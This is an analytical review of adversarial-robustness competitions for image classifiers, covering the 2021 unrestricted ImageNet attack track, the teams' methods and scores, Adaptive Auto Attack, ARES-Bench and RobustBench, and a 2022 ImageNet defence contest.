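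Chen and colleagues write that GoodAdv had the lowest ASR and score of the five teams in both early stages but rose to second place because most of its images had "good visual quality". They are wrong about the stage II score, which was lower for fangzheng00. Their explanation is also doubtful, because the image measures reduced GoodAdv's stage II score by about a quarter, more than for any other team in the table except fangzheng00.

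GoodAdv's ASR in the final would settle the matter, but Chen and colleagues do not give it. Nor do Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021), in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, a later paper by two of the team's members and a colleague. It is possible to work out a lower limit. Liu, Zhang and Zhang published the average quality of the top six teams' successful images, which they calculated as

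$$\text{Average quality} = \frac{5 \times \mathrm{Final}}{5000 \times \mathrm{ASR}}$$

They compare their 2.85 with a runner-up's 2.3. If 2.3 was the second-best average, GoodAdv's average was at most 2.3, so it needed an ASR of about 92% or more to reach its final score.

The 2.3 belonged to fangzheng00, whose reported final ASR of 78.38% gives an average quality of 2.30. Advers reported 95.48%, which gives 1.90. The remaining averages among the top six are 2.26, 2.15 and 2.1, so GoodAdv's was at most 2.26 and its ASR at least 93%. GoodAdv therefore seems to have finished second mainly because its images fooled the target so often, since fangzheng00 came fifth with slightly higher average quality.

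These averages also fit a reversed quality scale, because Advers allowed larger changes to each pixel than fangzheng00 did and received the lower mark. Even the winner's images were not especially good, since 3 on that scale means "so so" and 2 means that the object "can not be recognized at a glance". But the averages count an image as zero if its meaning changed, so the marks for images that kept their meaning may have been somewhat higher.

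### Making noise that transfers

An attack that takes many steps against one model tends to exploit that model's peculiarities, which an unseen target may not share. Four of the top five teams drew on the same set of existing remedies. AdvRandom's version changes the PGD update as follows:

$$g_t = W * \nabla_x J\big(f(T(x_t)),\, y\big), \qquad m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_1}$$

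$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\right\}$$

T randomly resizes and pads the image, so the noise cannot depend on one exact layout. W smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels. The momentum term m, weighted by μ, keeps the attack from following every local fluctuation in the loss. Finally, f is an ensemble of models. Four of the contest report's co-authors, Dong, Pang, Su and Zhu, had helped to invent both the momentum and the smoothing techniques, so the winning entries built partly on the organisers' own research.

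**AdvRandom** added a way to choose the budget separately for each image. A fixed budget alters some images more than is needed to get them misclassified. But an attacker who cannot see the target does not know how much change is enough, and success against the models used to build the attack is a poor guide because the attack was tuned to them. The team therefore computed the noise on one ensemble of eight networks and tested it on a held-out ensemble of eight others.

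The program tried budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 (out of 255) in turn and stopped when the held-out ensemble gave the true class a probability below 0.01. For example, if that probability were 0.60 with a budget of 4, 0.08 with 6 and 0.004 with 8, the program would submit the third version without trying larger budgets. The strict threshold leaves a margin for error. A model can misclassify an image while still giving the true class a probability of 0.2 or 0.3, but such a narrow success might not carry over to another model.

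Liu, Zhang and Zhang also tested the idea outside the contest on 1,000 ImageNet images, using three networks to build the attack, three for validation and a seventh as the target. The best fixed budget fooled the target on 63.9% of images, and the adaptive budget on 69.4%. The average reward for small changes, defined as one divided by the budget, was also 18% higher with the adaptive budget. These results are somewhat optimistic for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, because the researchers chose the best threshold by checking which images fooled the target, as they explain in a longer version, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022). In the contest's final, they had to fix the threshold in advance.

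**Advers** changed how the attack uses random transformations. Resizing an image at random helps the noise transfer, but each random version also adds some useless variation to the gradient. At every step the team transformed the image nine times and averaged the nine gradients:

$$g = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} W * \nabla_x J\big(f(T_i(x_t)),\, y\big)$$

The useless parts tend to cancel, leaving the parts that the nine versions share. Advers left out momentum because it found that momentum made the noise easier to see. Its attack took 40 steps, so each image needed 360 gradient computations through the ensemble. That would have broken the white-box track's limit, but the unrestricted track had no such limit. The team's 95.48% success rate was the second highest in the final, but its budget of 32/255 left its images with the lowest average quality among the top six.

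**fangzheng00** rotated the image by up to 30 degrees in either direction, along with the usual resizing and padding, before computing each gradient. It used eight networks, four trained normally and four trained adversarially, and ran for 100 steps with a budget of 16/255.

### Changing what people notice least

**DemiguiseWoo** included image quality in its attack's loss, which combined cross-entropy with LPIPS and the mean squared pixel difference between the original and adversarial images. *Demiguise Attack* (2021), whose title the team's name echoes, describes the same approach of optimising an adversarial loss and a perceptual distance together. LPIPS was also part of the machine score, so the team was directly optimising part of that score.

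However, the formula in the contest report cannot be quite right. It adds all three terms with plus signs, and the attack moves the image in the direction that increases the total, so positive weights would make the image look less like the original. The two similarity terms need negative weights, and anyone reimplementing the attack should check this. The team also weakened the noise along the edges of objects to make it less visible.

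**GoodAdv** took a different route and altered the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine texture, where people are less likely to notice a change. The team multiplied the strength of each pattern by a number from an "attention map", W, and converted the result back into an image:

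$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(W \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

Here 𝓕 is the Fourier transform and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This W is not the smoothing kernel above. The attack adjusts the map by following the gradient of the classifier's loss, with larger steps for high frequencies than for low ones. All three colour channels share one map, because separate maps produced visible colour shifts. Multiplication can only strengthen or weaken patterns already in the picture.

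The approach has a weakness in this contest because blurring removes high frequencies, and the organisers blurred every image in the first two stages. This may partly explain why GoodAdv's ASR was 46% in stage I, when each of the other four teams reached at least 78%. But if the team used the same method throughout, blurring cannot be the whole explanation, because GoodAdv's ASR rose to 76% in stage II under the same blur.

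Chen and colleagues list all five members of GoodAdv under Tsinghua, which co-organised the contest. They do not mention any special rules for entries from co-organising institutions.

### How unrestricted were the attacks?

Chen and colleagues wanted the contest to explore "large and visible modifications" that leave an image's meaning intact. Earlier researchers had done this by changing colours or textures, or by adding motion blur. Most winners instead added noise to pixels, as attackers in restricted contests do.

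| Team | Type of change | Most that a pixel value could change (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | noise | 4 to 64, chosen for each image |
| GoodAdv | reweighted frequencies | no stated limit |
| DemiguiseWoo | noise with a perceptual loss | about 16.6 |
| Advers | noise | 32 |
| fangzheng00 | noise | 16 |

Three teams set an explicit L∞ bound. DemiguiseWoo doesn't state its limit, but it took 45 steps of 0.36 and five of 0.072, so no pixel value could change by more than 16.56.

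The rules set no limit on the size of a change, but the scoring penalized large changes, which gave teams good reason to choose noise. LPIPS measures distance from the original photograph, and the top human mark went to images nearly identical to it. Advers tried several kinds of attack in stage I and settled on L∞ noise because it earned a higher machine score. An attack that convincingly turned a red car blue would have kept the object's meaning and could have looked entirely natural, but it would probably have received a lower mark than noise too faint to see.

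The noise was still considerable. Compared with the white-box track's limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, fangzheng00's limit was four times as large, Advers's eight times and AdvRandom's maximum sixteen times. Attacks designed to transfer also tend to damage images more visibly than plain PGD. Xiang and colleagues later compared attacks at the same limit of 8/255 and found that PGD lost less than 3% on the contest's FID term, while an attack that used momentum and random resizing lost 14 to 16%.

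## The benchmark and papers that followed

### The ARES benchmark

After the white-box contest, the organisers built a public benchmark on ARES. Dong and colleagues write that it combined the top five entries with standard attacks, such as PGD with 100 steps, and that anyone could upload a new attack or defence. They promised to maintain it.

In February 2023, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported tests of 55 ImageNet models. The benchmark, called ARES-Bench, appeared at the web address given in the contest report. Several of the contest's organisers from Tsinghua and Alibaba were among the authors, but the study used none of the winning attacks. Its white-box tests relied on PGD, FGSM (a one-step relative of PGD) and AutoAttack.

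The most robust model was Swin-L, a large vision transformer that the researchers had trained adversarially. It kept 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the contest's budget for ImageNet. XCiT-L, the best model they took from the RobustBench leaderboard, kept 49.6%. A network called feature denoising, which appears to be one of the contest's two secret ImageNet targets, kept 41.0%. Each figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so Swin-L's lead over the best convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L at 60.1%, is less certain than its lead over the older models.

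The results also support the contest's premise that weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. PGD with 100 steps overstated the accuracy of every adversarially trained model in the comparison, by 1.6 points for Swin-L and by 7.8 for feature denoising, the largest gap. Feature denoising was one of the contest's targets, so for at least one target a better attack could lower accuracy well below the PGD figure.

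Chang Liu and colleagues also replaced the contest's single budget with a range of budgets. For each image they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded, then plotted accuracy against budget. Which of two models is more accurate can depend on the budget. The feature denoising network, which its developers had trained with a budget of 16/255, did worse at 4/255 than an ordinary adversarially trained network of the same type (41.0% against 46.7%), but better at 8/255.

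Details of training mattered about as much as the choice of model. A smaller Swin network kept 48.7% with plain adversarial training and 55.6% with four additions. Mixup, the blending technique that the workshop's best paper had tried to improve on, accounted for 5.2 of the 6.9 points gained. However, adversarial training lowered Swin-L's average across ten sets of images, which ranged from ordinary photographs to sketches and damaged pictures, from 56.9% to 44.7%.

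The organisers seem to have stopped developing the platform. According to thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, the Tsinghua group's code page, ARES now also covers object detectors and robust training. But as of March 2025, the last change listed in Ecosyste.ms' *ARES 2.0*, an independent record of the same code, was from 15 October 2023. This is only indirect evidence about ARES-Bench itself, because a leaderboard can continue without new code.

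### Adaptive Auto Attack

Green hand, the winners of the white-box track, developed their entry into Adaptive Auto Attack, which they presented at CVPR 2022. It chooses better starting points than ODI and has a fixed rule for giving up on images.

The new starting points build on the team's finding that the directions in which ODI succeeds differ from model to model. Ye Liu and colleagues ran ODI with 50 restarts on each of 11 defences. Over the successful directions, they averaged the number for the true class and the number for the wrong class that the model chose. Without a bias, both averages would be close to zero.

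Every model showed a bias, but some did not follow the expected pattern. In some of these, successful directions raised the outputs for both classes. In the others, they raised the output for the true class and lowered it for the wrong one, the opposite of what the attack is meant to do.

After its first, random round, Adaptive Auto Attack draws the number for the true class, y, from a lopsided range:

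$$w_y \sim \begin{cases} U(-0.5,\ 0.1) & \text{if successful directions lowered the true class} \\ U(-0.1,\ 0.5) & \text{if they raised it} \end{cases}$$

U means every value in the range is equally likely. The attack also picks one wrong class at random and gives it 0.8 or −0.8, depending on which sign had worked. The other classes keep random numbers, so the starting points stay varied. On a model with the expected bias, a picture of a cat might get −0.3 for cat, 0.8 for truck and random values for the other eight classes.

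The paper's formula for finding the bias is puzzling because it adds up the numbers for each class over all successful directions, regardless of the image's true class. "Cat" is the right answer for some images and a wrong one for others, so the two effects would partly cancel. The researchers presumably added them up by role (true class or wrong class) instead, since their finding concerns roles.

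To check that the direction matters, they also ran the attack with the learned directions reversed. On all 11 models, the learned directions did better than random ones and the reversed directions did worse, which suggests the bias is real. Exploiting it helps mainly on a few unusual defences. On seven models the gain over ODI was only 0.10 to 0.18 points. The other four included feature scattering, where accuracy fell from 38.68% to 38.29%, and a defence called interpolation, where it fell from 42.52% to 40.01%. Reversing the directions on interpolation left accuracy at 55.47%.

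### When to give up on an image

Like the contest entry, the published attack uses an image's loss to measure its difficulty. The researchers used the margin loss, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. The attack has succeeded once the margin loss is above zero.

They attacked five defences with up to 2,000 steps per image, then checked how the images on which the attack eventually succeeded had ranked by loss. After 100 steps, those images were in the top 60%. With more steps they moved into the top 5%, and some into the top 0.1%. An attacker can therefore drop a growing share of the lowest-loss images as the attack proceeds and miss few successful attacks.

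At restart r, counting from zero, the attack drops a share of the images and gives the rest a set number of steps:

$$\text{share dropped} = 0.1\,r, \qquad \text{steps} = 25 + 5\,r$$

With 10,000 images, the first round gives each image 25 steps. By the fifth round (r = 4), the attack has dropped 4,000 images and gives 45 steps to each of the others on which it has not yet succeeded. The number of steps per round stops growing at 50. After the share of images dropped reaches 90%, it rises more slowly to 97%, which leaves at most 300 images. The schedule fits the evidence fairly well, because the attack drops 40% of the images only after the rest have had 130 steps.

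Ye Liu and colleagues compared the finished attack with AutoAttack on 47 defended models, 35 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100, using the same settings throughout.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Forward passes / gradients per image | Accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack (%) | Forward passes / gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04 | 4,720 / 1,170 | 59.98 | 409 / 201 |
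| TRADES | 53.08 | 4,200 / 1,040 | 53.01 | 363 / 178 |
| Feature scattering | 36.62 | 3,000 / 820 | 36.31 | 1,102 / 544 |

Adaptive Auto Attack gave the lower accuracy on every model, by 0.1 points on average, or about 10 images in 10,000. The difference is small but hard to dispute, because each extra success is an actual image within the budget that the model gets wrong.

The saving in computation is more useful. The researchers claim a tenfold speed-up, but that counts forward passes. Their attack needed about a fifth as many gradient computations as AutoAttack, though about two thirds as many against feature scattering. The published attack uses roughly twice the computation per image that the contest allowed, so it cannot be exactly the program that won.

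The contest left open whether giving up on hard images is a good strategy, and one of their experiments offers some evidence. They took ODI with 500 steps per image, added the learned directions, and then added the rule for dropping images. The rule lowered accuracy further on all four defences tested, by 0.08 to 0.14 points on three and by 1.17 on feature scattering. This result supports the approach of green hand and S3L over that of BalaBala2020, which spent its spare computation on the hardest images.

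### The standard test today

AutoAttack has remained the standard test despite the computation it requires. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks benchmark records, describes RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking as using AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same as in the contest. The page lists only three results, the highest being 71.1% robust accuracy, so the true record may be higher. A 2020 network that appears to have been one of the contest's secret targets kept 62.70% accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack.

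A fixed test can also lead to overfitting. *RobustBench* (2020) notes that researchers usually tried new attacks on the same two public models for each image set, and that some attacks may have become overfitted to those models. The contest's organisers had tried to avoid this by using secret models. RobustBench instead offers a collection of more than 80 models and invites researchers to submit results from attacks adapted to a particular defence. Those results also help expose defences that do well against AutoAttack but badly against other attacks.

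### Unrestricted attacks after the contest

Chen and colleagues promised at the end of their report on the ImageNet track to turn the collected attacks into a benchmark for unrestricted attacks, but it does not seem to have appeared. Many of the same people made ARES-Bench, but all its attacks have a fixed limit on how much they can change an image.

Liu, Zhang and Zhang, who won the track, first presented their method of choosing a noise budget for each image at a workshop of the 2021 ICML machine-learning conference. In that paper, they found that swapping the group of networks used to build the noise with the group used to check it changed the success rate considerably, and that adding networks to both groups improved the results.

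Their longer 2022 version describes how to choose the groups without using the target. The attacker first measures how often noise built on each network fools each of the others. The best division has the lowest average rate of such transfer, both within each group and from the first group to the second. An attack built on networks that differ in this way is less likely to exploit a quirk they all share. Over six sets of trials, the average correlation between this rate and the attack's final score was about −0.82, so lower transfer tended to go with higher scores.

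The choice of groups mattered about as much as the adaptive budget. Liu, Zhang and Zhang tried three ways of grouping the same six networks, using a score that multiplies the success rate by the reward for small changes. The adaptive budget scored higher than a fixed one in all three groupings, raising the score from 8.66% to 11.6% in the best. It reached only 8.23% in the worst grouping, which is lower than the fixed budget's score in the best.

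The longer paper also moves beyond pixel noise. The new attack passes an image through an encoder, which produces many channels of features, and changes the average μ and the spread of each channel. These carry much of an image's style, such as its colours and textures. A decoder then turns the altered features back into a picture:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = e^{\tau^{\sigma}} \cdot \big(\phi(x) - \mu\big) + e^{\tau^{\mu}} \cdot \mu$$

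Here φ(x) is the original features, and the attack adjusts the two values of τ. With the paper's maximum setting of 3.5, the attack can make each channel's average and spread up to 3.5 times larger or smaller. An extra loss term discourages changes to the picture's content.

Earlier attacks of this kind transferred badly. The original version of the feature attack fooled the unseen target on 12.4% of images, and an attack that changes colours fooled it on 9.1%. Liu, Zhang and Zhang reached 58.3% after adding momentum, random resizing and the adaptive budget. They then tested ten other models on 1,000 images, and the table gives the accuracy of four.

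| Model | Unaltered images (%) | Pixel noise (%) | Style changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 66.9 | 64.7 | 28.5 |
| ResNeXt101-DenoiseAll (adversarially trained) | 80.3 | 78.7 | 47.8 |
| Swin-L (no adversarial training) | 99.1 | 66.6 | 61.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 99.5 | 81.3 | 86.0 |

Adversarial training protected almost completely against transferred noise but little against style changes. This supports the warning by Kurakin and colleagues that such protection is specific to the changes used in training. EfficientNet-L2, a type of network the contest had used as a target in stage II, was the most resistant to the style changes.

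The researchers say these altered images keep the meaning of the originals, but unlike in the contest, people did not check them. The researchers cite EfficientNet-L2's 86% accuracy as evidence that the images look natural. A classifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for human judgement, especially in research on how classifiers and people differ. People might also misread some of the images that made the attack succeed.

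Other researchers have since pursued the same goal of small changes that transfer between models. *HORNET*, by Wu, Cinà and colleagues, describes a process that tests each altered image on the target, lowers the limit on the change after a success and raises it after a failure. This avoids having to guess how much change is enough, but it requires access to the target that the contest's entrants did not have.

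Advers, the fourth-placed team, published its gradient refining method in a separate paper. Another reason to average the gradients, according to Chen and colleagues, is that smoothing them, which most of the top teams also did, magnifies the randomness that resizing adds.

### A contest for defences

In 2022 the Tsinghua organisers ran a contest that reversed the roles. It was one of ten topics in a competition that the government of Huangpu, a district of Guangzhou, had asked Pazhou Laboratory to host. According to *Introduction to the Greater Bay Area (Huangpu) International Algorithm Case Competition* (Zhang and Xu, 2023), each topic had 1 million yuan in prizes, including 600,000 for first place. The ten topics together attracted 1,678 teams, and the final took place on 28 November 2022.

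The topic's official title covered both attack and defence algorithms, but entrants submitted only defended models. The CVPR workshop had also advertised both, but delivered only attacks. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Competition on robust deep learning* that they wanted to encourage defences for ImageNet because most earlier work had used smaller image sets. Entrants could train on extra data. In the final round, each team could also contribute test images, and the organisers drew the final test set from all the contributions.

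The organisers ran a set of attacks, A, on each model f at four budgets:

$$\mathrm{Score}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big], \qquad \mathrm{Score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\varepsilon \in \{0,2,4,8\}} \mathrm{Score}(\varepsilon)$$

Taking the minimum means an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The NIPS 2017 contest averaged over attacks, so a defence could win even if one attack defeated it. The budgets are out of 255, and a budget of zero means the images are unaltered. A model with accuracies of 80%, 72%, 62% and 40% at the four budgets would score 63.5.

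Dong and colleagues found that training with a budget of 8/255 improved results at 8/255 but worsened them on unaltered images and at 2/255. Because this formula rewards a compromise, their best model, a version of Swin-L that took larger images as input, was trained with a budget of 4/255. They started from a network already trained on a bigger image collection and raised the training budget gradually over the first five passes through the data, to limit the loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

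They don't name a winning team. Parts of their account read as if they had entered the competition, since they mention stopping some training runs for lack of time and choosing settings "to obtain a better score based on the competition rules", so the model they describe may be the winning entry. Two of the five authors, Chang Liu and Wenzhao Xiang, had competed in 2021 as members of GoodAdv. None of the five lists an Alibaba affiliation.

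The 2021 white-box track had used only adversarially trained models, partly because their gradients are reliable. The Huangpu rules carried over the restriction on gradients by banning defences that hide them. The organisers explained that breaking such a defence usually takes an attack designed for it, and that they could not design one automatically for every entry.
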